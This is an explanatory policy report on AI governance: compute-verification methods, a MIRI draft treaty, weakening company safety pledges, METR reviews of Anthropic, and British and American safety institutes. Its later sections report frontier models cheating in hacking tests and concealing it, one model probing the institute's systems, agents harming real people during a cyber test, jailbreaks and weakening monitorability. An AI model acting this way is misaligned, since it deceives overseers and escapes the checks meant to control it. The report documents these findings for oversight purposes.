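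Proof-based methods use mathematics and cryptography to let an outsider check a developer's claims without having to trust the developer. A developer can already publish a digital fingerprint of a model or a training log, which makes later changes to the file detectable. Researchers have also proved cryptographically that a small model produced a particular output. Proving a whole frontier training run this way would still take far too much computation.

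A cheaper alternative is to repeat samples of the work. The developer saves the model at regular intervals during training, and inspectors rerun randomly chosen intervals and compare the results. If the developer falsified 10 percent of a long log, checking 20 intervals would catch it 88 percent of the time. If it falsified 1 percent, the chance would fall to 18 percent, and inspectors would need to check about 300 intervals to raise it to 95 percent. Engineers also have to allow for small differences in the results, because large groups of chips don't always repeat a calculation exactly.

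Infrastructure-based methods measure the equipment itself. Counting chips and metering electricity need no new science, and network taps, which copy the data passing through a cable, are ordinary products. Training a large model requires constant, heavy traffic between chips, so traffic patterns help distinguish it from other work. Chips that securely report their own activity would reveal more, but China and the United States may not trust each other's chips to report accurately. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* proposes controlling and checking the information that moves in and out of the chips, so neither side has to trust them. Engineers still have to show that such equipment resists tampering at full scale and doesn't leak secrets.

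An Oxford-led report, *Verification for International AI Governance*, finds that countries could verify some agreements with existing hardware, even under pessimistic assumptions about the technology and the politics. Verifying rules on AI development and use in data centres looks possible within a few years, given serious effort. But Patel expects AI to match the best human experts in every field in a few years too.

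### Finding what a country doesn't declare

All these checks apply only to chips that inspectors know about. If a country owned the equivalent of a million H100s and its register missed 1 percent of them, the ten thousand unregistered chips could perform 10^24 operations in three days. A secret site with a thousand chips would need about 1.4 megawatts of electricity, including cooling, which an ordinary factory could plausibly use. It would be much harder to spot than the giant data centres companies are now building.

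Inspectors would therefore have to combine several kinds of evidence. amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* suggests using technical tools alongside intelligence, audits and whistleblowers. If three methods each have a 50 percent chance of exposing a site and fail independently, there is an 88 percent chance that at least one will expose it. They may not fail independently, though, because a government that can keep a thousand engineers from talking can probably also falsify a site's electricity bills.

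Unless algorithms improve a great deal, a project to build the world's most powerful model would probably need far more than a thousand chips, which would make it easier for inspectors to find. Hidden sites are therefore a smaller problem for an agreement signed soon than for one signed in ten years, when better algorithms might need fewer chips.

### A draft agreement to prevent superintelligence

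Yudkowsky's institute, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), has published the text of an agreement that would use many of these methods. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a coalition led by the United States and China that would halt progress towards superintelligence until it can proceed safely, while people keep using today's safe AI applications.

The draft bans training runs above 10^24 operations and puts those between 10^22 and 10^24 under monitoring. By outside estimates, GPT-4, released in 2023, used about 20 times the computing the limit would allow. Anyone with more than the equivalent of 16 H100s would have to keep the chips in a declared, monitored facility. At the speed assumed above, 16 H100s would need about five years to reach 10^24 operations, so a few stray chips would not matter much.

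Limits on computing would not be enough by themselves. If algorithms became three times as efficient every year, after three years a training run of 10^24 operations would achieve what takes 2.7 × 10^25 today, which is more than GPT-4 used. Scher and colleagues would therefore also prohibit research that advances towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify. This is probably the hardest part to police, because people can develop useful ideas without a data centre or anything else that inspectors could count.

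Members would track chips from the factory onwards, monitor how owners use them, and inspect suspected secret sites. They could respond to a breach with sanctions and, if the danger were serious enough, sabotage or a military attack on the hardware. Members would also deny chips to non-members, and could take the same forcible measures against any that tried to build a superintelligence.

In 2022 Yudkowsky asked what violence Critch's immune system would use on countries that refused to submit. The MIRI draft answers directly with an enforcement clause. Enforcement would be a pivotal process by Critch's definition, since several states would share the work, but to an unwilling country it might feel much like a pivotal act. It would also be extremely dangerous against a state with nuclear weapons. The clause is more credible if the two strongest AI powers both belong to the agreement, and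 much less credible if one of them is the target. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for such an agreement doesn't yet exist.

### Would cheating pay?

Sceptics of such a deal say that the gains from AI are too large for either country to keep a promise of restraint. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, accepts that restraint is rational only if each side is confident that the other is constrained too, and proposes replacing trust with shared warning signs and enforceable brakes. If inspectors can discover a secret project early, the other country can resume its own work or stop the project, so the cheater gains little.

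The more a government could gain by cheating, the more likely inspectors must be to catch it in time. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, where successful cheating was worth 5, a one-in-three chance of timely detection was enough to deter it. If successful cheating were worth 20 and the other payoffs were unchanged, the chance would have to be 89 percent. Deterring a government that expects a superintelligence to give it control of the world would therefore require almost perfect inspections. A government that expects the superintelligence to escape its makers' control would have little reason to cheat, even without inspections.

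So the reply to this objection works well if the temptation to cheat is modest, but poorly if it is enormous. A limit set far below the dangerous level would help, because a cheater would have to exceed it by a wide margin to reach that level, giving inspectors more chances to notice. This is a good argument for MIRI's low threshold, but setting the limit so far below the dangerous level is also part of the reason governments are unlikely to accept it.

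### Would inspection give away secrets?

The other common objection is that inspections might reveal secrets, a concern that Coe and Vaynman raised about arms control in general. AI inspectors might see military plans, customers' data or the design of a company's best model. American officials already accuse Chinese companies of stealing AI technology, so they would be reluctant to let Chinese inspectors into a laboratory.

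Lawfare describes a possible cryptographic solution. One country runs an agreed program on its private records and gives the other only the result, with proof that it used the right program and the right records. A Chinese official could then learn, without seeing an American company's code, that the company had stayed below the limit. The idea has support in China too. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, a commentary on Tsinghua University's website, Dong argues that cryptography can already prove that something happened without revealing anything about a model's weights or data.

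These techniques protect the contents of a record but can't show that it is complete. Someone still has to confirm that no chips are missing from it, and that may mean visiting sites whose location is secret. Military data centres would be the hardest case.

Governments may leave such sites out of a treaty. War on the Rocks recounts how the nuclear test ban talks failed to produce a comprehensive ban, and the 1963 treaty excluded underground tests, which required intrusive inspections. The treaty was still useful because it greatly reduced radioactive fallout. An AI treaty that exempted military projects could likewise lower the risk by restraining companies, but the exempt projects might include the most dangerous ones.

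### How far an incident channel is from restraint

| Test | Incident channel | MIRI draft |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | The United States and China | A coalition led by both, with measures against outsiders |
| Binding force | No public legal duty to report | Bans on large training runs and dangerous research |
| Verification | None announced | Chip tracking, monitoring and inspections |
| Enforcement | None announced | From sanctions to military force |
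| Speed | Agreed a little over four months after the Beijing summit | No government has proposed it |
| Durability | Depends on relations between the two governments | Meant to last until development is safe |

The channel does better only on speed, mainly because it requires so little. It puts no limits on what developers can build, but it could still lower the risk. If an AI agent from one country attacked the other's power grid without orders, a quick call might prevent retaliation, and an early warning of an escaped model could give the other side time to protect its networks.

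Even this works only if the other side answers, and China's defence minister declined a call from the American defence secretary after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023. A government might also hesitate to report an accident that would embarrass one of its leading companies or reveal what a secret model could do.

The Cold War gives some reason to hope that small steps lead to larger ones. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, and reached their first agreement to limit strategic nuclear missiles nine years later, in 1972. A similar gap would put the first limits on AI in 2035, five years before Erdil's median date for full automation and well after Patel's forecast for superhuman experts.

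Governments could shorten that interval by working on verification before they agree on limits. Carnegie Endowment (2026) suggests that the countries start modestly by sharing how they test models for dangerous abilities, such as discovering new pathogens or evading human control. The Institute for Progress goes further and recommends that the United States use the dialogue to prepare verification measures with China. Neither step requires a promise to stop building anything. If the Oxford-led report is right that the equipment needs a few years of serious effort, leaders who wait for a disaster before starting would have no good way to verify an agreement when they wanted one.

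## Company safety promises checked against conduct

A deal between the United States and China would restrain AI companies, several of which promised between 2023 and 2025 to stop building a model if they couldn't make it safe. If the leading developers all kept such a promise, they would achieve much of what a treaty would, without waiting for one.

### What the companies promised

In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed with the White House on eight voluntary commitments, none of which requires a company to stop building anything. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple in July 2024. The companies promised to test models for dangerous abilities, share information about risks, protect their models' weights (the trained parameters) from theft, and reward outsiders who report flaws. They also promised to label AI-generated images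 and sound, publish their models' abilities and limits, study AI's risks to society, and apply AI to problems such as climate change.

The companies went further at the Seoul summit in May 2024. Sixteen of them, including the Chinese developer Zhipu, signed the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (AGORA, 2024). Each promised to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit, setting thresholds above which a model's risks would be intolerable. If safeguards could not keep the risks below those thresholds, they promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

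Carnegie Endowment (2024) calls promises of this kind "if-then commitments". The developer commits to having certain safeguards in place if a model has a given dangerous ability, and to delaying the model if the safeguards aren't ready. People who disagree about when a danger will arrive can still agree on what to do if it does.

Each company sets its own thresholds, and nobody is responsible for deciding whether it has crossed one. The Seoul text also says that a company's approach "may evolve", provided the company explains the change publicly. A company can therefore weaken its framework and argue that it has kept its promise.

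### What the scorecards measure

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 companies that signed the commitments on what they had published by the end of 2024. It divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has a programme to detect insider threats. A company earned a point only if its own documents showed that it met the indicator. The average score was 53 percent, with OpenAI highest at 83 percent and Apple lowest at 13 percent.

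Two researchers scored every item separately and agreed on 76 percent of them. Companies earned about half the points, so two people guessing at that rate would agree about half the time. That puts the scorers only halfway between chance and perfect agreement. The team settled the disputed items by discussion and blamed much of the disagreement on vague wording. Small differences between companies therefore mean little. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, averaged 74 percent and the other ten companies averaged 41 percent, a gap that is harder to dismiss.

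The companies did best on labelling AI-generated images and sound, averaging 92 percent, but eight of the 16 made no such products and earned most of these points automatically. The other eight averaged 84 percent. The companies did worst on protecting model weights. Wang and colleagues give the average for this area as 17 percent in their abstract but 22.9 percent in their results. The lower figure must be right, because eleven companies scored zero and none scored above two-thirds, so the average can't exceed 21 percent.

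If security really is that poor, it undermines the other promises, since a thief who copies a model isn't bound by them. But a zero means only that the researchers found no public evidence. Most of the commitments don't require companies to publish what they do, and publishing details of their defences could help attackers. Points can also mislead. Meta earned one for protecting children because it works with child-safety groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting some child abuse. The scores are therefore a better guide to what companies disclose than to how they behave.

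Counting safety frameworks has the same weakness. Before the Seoul deadline, METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, found detailed policies from only Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. In March 2025, a month after the Paris summit, METR (2025) counted nine more, plus similar documents from IBM and Samsung. The deadline probably helped, but not every company that had promised a framework published one. Zhipu, now called Z.ai, still had none in mid-2026, and reviewers were still urging the French company Mistral, another Seoul signer, to publish a full one.

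Those reviewers were the seven experts who graded nine companies for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). They assessed 37 indicators, using public material and a survey of the companies. The table gives the companies' overall grades and their grades in two of the six subjects. "Existential safety" covers companies' plans for keeping control of AI far more capable than today's.

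| Company | Overall | Safety framework | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | D |
| Meta | D+ | C- | F |
| Z.ai | D- | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | F |
| xAI | F | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F | F | F |
| Mistral | F | F | F |

The institute campaigns against superintelligence, and each reviewer decides how to weight the indicators, so another panel might grade differently. Still, the grades suggest that writing a policy is easier than having a plan that experts believe would work, since every company did at least as well on its framework as on existential safety, and most did better.

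Direct evidence of conduct is much rarer. At the Bletchley summit, four developers agreed to let governments test their models before release. Nearly six months later, three of them had not given the British safety institute pre-release access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024).

Other lapses become public only because a company reports them. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed that it had run 133 million exchanges with contractors over eleven months without its bioweapon filters (The Next Web, *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*). Anthropic had received the best grades in the index a month earlier, and nobody could have found the lapse by reading its framework. A less open company could have had the same lapse without its grades being lowered.

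### How the promise to stop changed

The frameworks have grown longer and in some ways stricter. Google DeepMind's now covers manipulation, misaligned models and models used only inside the company. Meta has added provisions on loss of control, and Anthropic has committed to outside audits. But according to the Future of Life Institute, all three companies and OpenAI weakened or dropped their pledges to pause unilaterally over the same period.

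| Company | Earlier policy | Later policy |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2023: "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if safeguards fall behind | 2026: no general promise to stop alone; delay if it leads the race and sees a significant risk of catastrophe |
| OpenAI | 2023: only models rated "high" risk or below after safeguards "can be developed further" | 2025: "we may adjust our requirements" if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards |
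| Google DeepMind | 2024: put a model on hold, or add other protections, if it reaches a threshold before safeguards are ready | 2025: adopting the safeguards may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones |

Under its new clause, OpenAI would relax a safeguard only after confirming that the risk had really changed and announcing the adjustment, and it would still keep its protections at a more cautious level. Before Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026, it had also allowed itself to lower its safeguards in response to a careless rival. The third version of that policy went further and dropped the general promise to pause, which had lasted 29 months. Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace.

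In an assurance game, a worried company that expects its rivals to race would behave this way. A conditional pledge can even help if the prospect of every company abandoning its safeguards deters any of them from going first.

A clause that lets a company loosen its safeguards when a competitor does also lets one company's breach spread. Suppose four companies each have an independent 90 percent chance of keeping a safeguard. With unconditional pledges, an average of 3.6 companies keep it. If each company drops the safeguard as soon as any other does, all four keep it 66 percent of the time and none keeps it otherwise, for an average of 2.6. The real effect should be smaller, because the actual clauses allow companies to loosen their safeguards but don't require it. But the companies' promises now depend partly on the least careful developer, which is the weakest-link problem that a pivotal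 process has to solve.

Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, lists the new policy among Anthropic's failings, saying it "abandons unilateral commitments to slow or stop". Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied that the changes were necessary for flexibility and that Anthropic should be judged by what it has given up for safety, such as revenue lost to its strict filters on biology and to the delayed release of its Mythos model. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reprints the exchange.

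Those sacrifices are better evidence of good intentions than a policy document, because they cost money. But Anthropic made them at its own discretion. The 2023 pledge was valuable because rivals and governments could know in advance what Anthropic would do, even when stopping was expensive. A company that decides case by case may behave just as well, but others can't plan around its decisions.

### What an outside reviewer could see

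Anthropic now publishes regular reports on the risks from its models and lets outsiders review them. In its August 2026 report, the company argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low as of July. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They used the internal version of the report, which includes material Anthropic withheld from the public.

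Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because its models weren't yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and much less because of its safeguards or training. That reason for reassurance will weaken as models become more capable. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples in the unpublished material also led them to think Anthropic monitored its models less well than the public evidence suggested.

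The reviewers relied entirely on Anthropic's own account, and Anthropic could have redacted their review or blocked its publication, although it did neither. Outsiders can still catch errors through such reviews. When METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic report, on the risk that AI would automate research, it found that the company had counted a missing survey answer as a "no". METR accepted that the risk was very low, but only because of evidence from outside the report.

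On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff nearly the same access to internal tools and systems as its own risk team. With this access, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk was low in July, but found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. Anthropic was more confident that they had not. This difference matters because an if-then commitment depends on someone noticing when its condition has been met. Anthropic had also revised the threshold since its previous report, according to the contents list of its *Risk Report* (2026).

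The public could not check METR's reasoning, though. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. The reviewers had seen little evidence in October, when they published everything they wrote. They had seen far more by November but could publish much less of it. Inspectors under a treaty would face the same trade-off between access and secrecy, except that the information would be kept from a rival state rather than from rival companies.

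Gyges (2026) answers "No" in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, arguing that METR has too few staff, is too close to the people it assesses, and has only the powers that Anthropic chooses to give it. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that hosts some of them. Amodei has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but those supervisors have the backing of a government that can force a bank to change course.

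METR's published criticism suggests that METR is more independent than Gyges allows. The objection about authority is harder to answer, because METR can tell the world that a model is dangerous but can't stop anyone from releasing it. Poirier and Hoffman found that, among treaties outside trade and finance, oversight and transparency had no detectable effect by themselves. METR's reviews may have more effect, because Anthropic's customers, employees and regulators can act on them.

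Outside checks have also begun to cover more than one company. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) presents a pilot study with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI of the risk that AI agents used inside these companies might go rogue. xAI did not take part, nor did any Chinese developer.

### What happens when several companies are involved

Each framework sets out when one company should hold back its own model. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, points out that none of them covers what companies, cloud providers and governments should do together when prevention fails. Suppose a model copies itself to servers outside its developer's control but cannot improve itself further. The developer might have to ask cloud companies to search for the copies, rivals to check their own systems, and officials to decide whether to shut down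 a data centre. These organisations would be discussing the problem for the first time, without knowing what the others were prepared to do.

Other dangerous fields have worked out such arrangements in advance. Governments must report certain disease outbreaks to the World Health Organization within a set time, and nuclear agencies use a common scale to rate the severity of accidents. Mengesha also cites an experiment by Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg in which players had to contribute to a common fund to avert a catastrophe. When the players didn't know how much was needed, cooperation collapsed, even though they understood the stakes and would all have preferred to cooperate. AI companies are in a similar position because they disagree about where the danger begins and can't tell how the others would respond to it.

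Mengesha proposes a registry of emergency plans run by a public authority. Officials would describe possible emergencies. Companies, infrastructure operators and government agencies would then each file a plan stating what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they would commit. The authority would look for gaps and run exercises. Companies might also post a bond, which they would lose if they failed to act as promised. The participants wouldn't have to agree on how likely a disaster is.

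This arrangement comes closest to a pivotal process of any that companies and researchers have proposed for safety frameworks, because it assigns different acts to different institutions and shows each of them what the others will do. By contrast, the current clauses about rivals specify which protections a company might drop if a competitor is careless, but not what the other companies would do to make that competitor stop. Mengesha therefore counts Anthropic's clause as a relaxation of the company's commitments.

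The proposal is untested, and Mengesha acknowledges that organisations might file impressive plans that they could not or would not carry out. A registry would be most useful for accidents that leave time to respond. If the first serious failure killed everyone, as Yudkowsky expects, the plans would never be used.

### A first step towards law, or a substitute for it

The companies that made the White House commitments intended to follow them until regulations on the same subjects took effect. Amodei argues more broadly that responsible companies start a "race to the top", in which their example raises standards across the industry and makes it easier to legislate. Anthropic supported SB 53, the California law that now requires large developers to publish frameworks, and Amodei says the company had argued for a stronger version. Lawmakers found it easier to require these frameworks because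 several companies already had them.

By 2026, laws were also influencing what companies promised. The Future of Life Institute links fuller safety frameworks from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI to approaching legal deadlines in the United States and the European Union. Legal pressure may therefore explain some of the improvement that companies present as voluntary.

The opposing view is that promises let companies look responsible while they avoid rules. President Trump rescinded President Biden's executive order on AI in January 2025, but the commitments Biden's White House had obtained remained in place, with no penalties for breaking them and no procedure for checking compliance. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concludes that the voluntary system has begun to weaken before governments have a lasting replacement. The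 index's reviewers also found that leaders at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI reassured the public about safety while their companies' commercial conduct and positions on legislation conflicted with those reassurances.

A law that requires companies to publish a framework and holds them to it may encourage them to promise less, because a weaker framework is easier to follow. Calvin accuses Anthropic of doing this with a separate "frontier compliance framework", which he says is weaker than its main policy and contains nothing binding about models used inside the company. Amodei again gives flexibility as the reason.

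Neither view fits the whole record. Voluntary frameworks prepared the way for laws that require frameworks, so they were not just a substitute for legislation. But the promise that mattered most for ending the danger, to stop if a model could not be made safe, weakened while the duty to publish grew stronger. There is also no comparable group of companies that made no promises, so nobody can tell whether governments would have acted sooner without the promises.

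Amodei now asks governments to slow the whole industry, after giving up Anthropic's own promise to pause. Both positions fit a company that is willing to slow down, but not before its competitors do. They also fit a company that wants to keep racing and expects governments to refuse, so Anthropic's lobbying on particular bills is better evidence of what it wants.

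## Government safety institutes and their powers

If METR concludes that a model is dangerous, it can only say so. Government testers are similarly limited. The British and American safety institutes, both founded in November 2023, still test models only when the developers agree.

### How a pre-deployment test works

A developer gives the institute access to a model before releasing it publicly. Sometimes the access is just to an early version of the interface customers will use. Testers can learn more from a version without the usual safeguards, because it shows what a thief or a skilled attacker could get out of the model.

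Capability evaluations measure what the model can do. Testers set it hacking exercises, ask it to solve problems in laboratory procedures, or give it a long software task and let it work alone. Safeguard evaluations measure how hard it is to make the model help with something it should refuse. Testers act as attackers and look for a "universal jailbreak", a general way around a model's safety rules.

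A safety institute reports its findings to the developer and its own government, and sometimes publishes a summary. The developer decides what to fix and whether to release the model. The British institute said from the start that it was not a regulator and that developers were responsible for release decisions.

In November 2024 the two institutes published their first joint test, of an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that Anthropic had released a month earlier. The American testers found that publicly known jailbreaks got past the model's built-in safeguards in most cases.

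Testing can show that a model can do something dangerous, but it can't show that a model is safe, because testers may not think of the prompt that works and rare behaviour may not appear in their runs. If an agent does something harmful once in 1,000 runs, 100 test runs have about a 10 percent chance of revealing it, and testers would need about 3,000 runs for a 95 percent chance. If customers ran the same agent a million times a day, they would encounter the behaviour about 1,000 times a day.

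Tests can also cause harm. In August 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute reported that AI agents had taken sustained action against real people during a cyber test. It had given the agents internet access to match the tools a real attacker would have, and they misused it in a few runs. In *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), the institute explains that it paused its highest-risk cyber tests, tightened internet access, and began to monitor runs as they happened. It was ready to resume most testing by the start of October.

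### The British and American institutes compared

The British and American governments created their institutes by executive action, and neither institute can force a company to hand over a model. British ministers placed theirs inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The Commerce Department placed the American one inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops measurement methods and technical standards.

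The American and British institutes differ most in size. The American institute gets $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026).

| | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Original name | AI Safety Institute | AI Safety Institute |
| Later names | AI Security Institute (February 2025) | Center for AI Standards and Innovation (June 2025), then Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (2026) |
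| Yearly budget | About $80 million | $10 million |
| Staff | More than 100 technical staff by 2025 | Far fewer, and no permanent director since July 2026 |
| Power to stop a release | None | None |
| Access to models | Voluntary | Voluntary agreements with five developers |
| Published work | Regular papers and a report on trends across models | Reports on particular models until 2026, and guidance on methods |

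MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI* reports that the American institute first signed access agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced similar agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. CAISI had also renegotiated the Anthropic and OpenAI agreements to fit the Commerce Secretary's directives and President Trump's AI Action Plan. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) confirms that the agreements let the government evaluate models before their public release.

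The centre will test the new partners' models in classified environments, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026). Testers there can use secret information about weapons and cyberattacks, but outsiders will find it harder to check their conclusions. The five agreements cover much of frontier AI development in the United States but no Chinese developer.

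### What changed besides the names

When Britain renamed its institute in February 2025, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said it would focus on security risks such as weapons, cyberattacks and serious crime, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. A new team began to study criminal misuse. The change of name made little difference for the risks that concerned Critch and Yudkowsky. The institute kept its research on whether people can control advanced AI, and the UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) lists autonomous behaviour among the main subjects of the institute's first two years of tests.

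The American change went further. *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a shift in emphasis from safety towards standards and innovation. The Commerce Department also told the centre to assess foreign AI systems and to protect American companies from what it considered unnecessary regulation abroad. In September 2025 the centre published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. It found that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions as those built on leading American models. The finding was useful, but it came after DeepSeek had released the models for anyone to download.

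The centre then lost two directors in 2026. The first lost the job within days in April, and the next, Chris Fall, resigned in July after about three months. The head of NIST has been acting director since. In June the administration reportedly told the centre to stop publishing reports on what leading models can do (Hsiao, 2026, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*). Members of Congress began asking in August why the reports had stopped.

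The centre still publishes on testing methods. In November it asked for comments on draft guidance, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). "Uplift" is the extra ability people gain by using AI. Terrill (2026) explains in *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon* that "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the federal government's new term for AI. Such guidance helps other testers do better work, but it doesn't show whether a particular model is dangerous.

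The rules for federal testing are secret too. After an executive order in June, the White House finished a voluntary framework in August but had not released it a month later, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. In November it declined to produce key documents about the framework, despite an agreement with a nonprofit that had sued for them, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

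Two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that political staff could alter or mute findings to suit the industry. Others think that closeness to the president could give the centre more influence and money. Both could happen, since a tester that reports straight to the president may influence policy more while the public learns less from its work.

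### The international network

In November 2024 the United States hosted the first meeting of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco. The other members were Australia, Britain, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the European Union.

Members had run three joint tests by July 2025. In the first, they ran the same evaluations on Meta's Llama 3.1 to see whether their results matched. The second covered safeguards in different languages, and the third covered AI agents, including whether they leak private information or assist with fraud. The members used these tests to agree on methods, not to decide whether any model was fit for release. Agreeing on methods is slow, but an international limit on dangerous capabilities would require it, because a company could otherwise dispute a failed test by pointing to a country where its model had passed.

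In December 2025 the members renamed the group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator. Like the American centre's name, the new name omits "safety", and it describes the group's joint tests more accurately.

China has never been a member of the network. At the time of the Paris summit in February 2025, Chinese institutions presented their own counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association, a coalition of existing universities, laboratories and state-backed research bodies. It does more to represent China in international discussions than to test models for the government. If the United States and China share testing methods, as Bessent expected before the Shenzhen meeting, they will have to do so outside the network.

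Britain's AI Security Institute also announced two smaller arrangements in 2026, an agreement with its Australian counterpart in May and a joint statement with Germany in June. Along with the Canadian institute Mila, it supplied the secretariat for the 2026 safety report by Bengio and colleagues. So although it has no legal powers, it has a good deal of influence over the evidence that governments read.

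### What the tests found

The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, drew on research into more than 30 advanced systems. The British government's announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, says that the time testers needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, roughly a 40-fold improvement. The testers could still bypass the safeguards of every system they tested. Several hours of work will put off a casual user, but a determined group can spend that long, and anyone who finds a jailbreak can share it.

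In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute reported that all five frontier models it checked had cheated in hacking exercises. Most did not admit it when questioned, according to *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026). In one test, which a configuration error had made impossible to solve, the model ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's testing systems and set off a security alert. The institute calls its figures lower-bound estimates because its monitor may have missed some attempts.

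Companies often use a second AI model to watch an agent's actions, its written reasoning or both, and to block the agent before it causes harm. In May 2026 the institute warned that the conditions for such oversight were likely to erode, and it then tracked them in its pre-deployment tests. The most worrying result came in December, when *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reported that many of these conditions were weakening, some faster than the institute had expected. This also makes the institute's own job harder, because testers use a model's reasoning to work out why it did something.

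### Whether a finding has stopped a model

OpenAI has changed its products in response to institutes' findings. It reported in September 2025 that American testers had found two new vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent, a system that carries out tasks on a computer. An attacker could have combined them with another technique to take over the agent's session and impersonate the user. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day, but ChatGPT Agent was already available to customers when the testers found it. British testers sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in the biological safeguards of ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, and the company strengthened some of them in response.

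There is no well-documented case of either institute's findings delaying a release. This is only weak evidence that it has never happened, because the tests are confidential and a developer may postpone a launch without saying why.

The American government used export controls, a power the testing centre doesn't have, to force a company to withdraw models. In June 2026 it cited national security and placed two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, under these controls, and Anthropic temporarily shut off every customer's access to them (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order*). The withdrawal showed that a government can act against a model within days, but the export rules set no published test that a developer could prepare for or an outsider could check.

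### Whether testing is enough to build on

Supporters see the institutes as the technical core of a future regulatory regime. Any law or treaty that limits dangerous models will need people who can tell which models are dangerous, and training those people and developing their methods takes years. Institutes that already have staff, tools and working relations with developers could start enforcing a rule much sooner than a new agency could. Car safety regulation shows how testing and binding standards could work together. American officials crash-test cars, publish the data and set national standards, which give carmakers a reason to care about the results.

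At first, companies may also share more under voluntary testing than under a legal duty, because engineers can discuss a flaw frankly with testers who have no power to punish them. The AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) says that it isn't trying to impose requirements on developers, but that the practices it works out with them could later inform formal standards.

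The counterargument is that testing without authority only documents the problem. A developer can withdraw its cooperation, ignore a bad result or advertise a good one. Oversight kept declining even as the British institute carefully measured the decline. Tests before release may also come too late. The institute says risks now emerge earlier, during development, so a model could cause harm inside the company before any outside tester sees it.

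The record so far supports the critics on what the institutes can do now, but the supporters have the better argument about what they could become. An institute wouldn't necessarily need the power to ban a model. The IAEA can't punish countries, but the Non-Proliferation Treaty requires most of them to admit its inspectors, and the agency can report breaches to the Security Council. AI testers have no right of entry, and no body is required to consider their warnings.

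The lack of a legal basis also makes the institutes easy to weaken. The American centre changed its mission, reportedly stopped publishing its findings on leading models and lost two directors within about 14 months, all by executive decision or resignation. Britain's institute has been steadier, has a larger budget and publishes more openly. But Britain has only one of the leading laboratories, Google DeepMind, which has an American owner, so Britain could not take over the American centre's role by itself.

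## Laws on frontier models, passed and weakened

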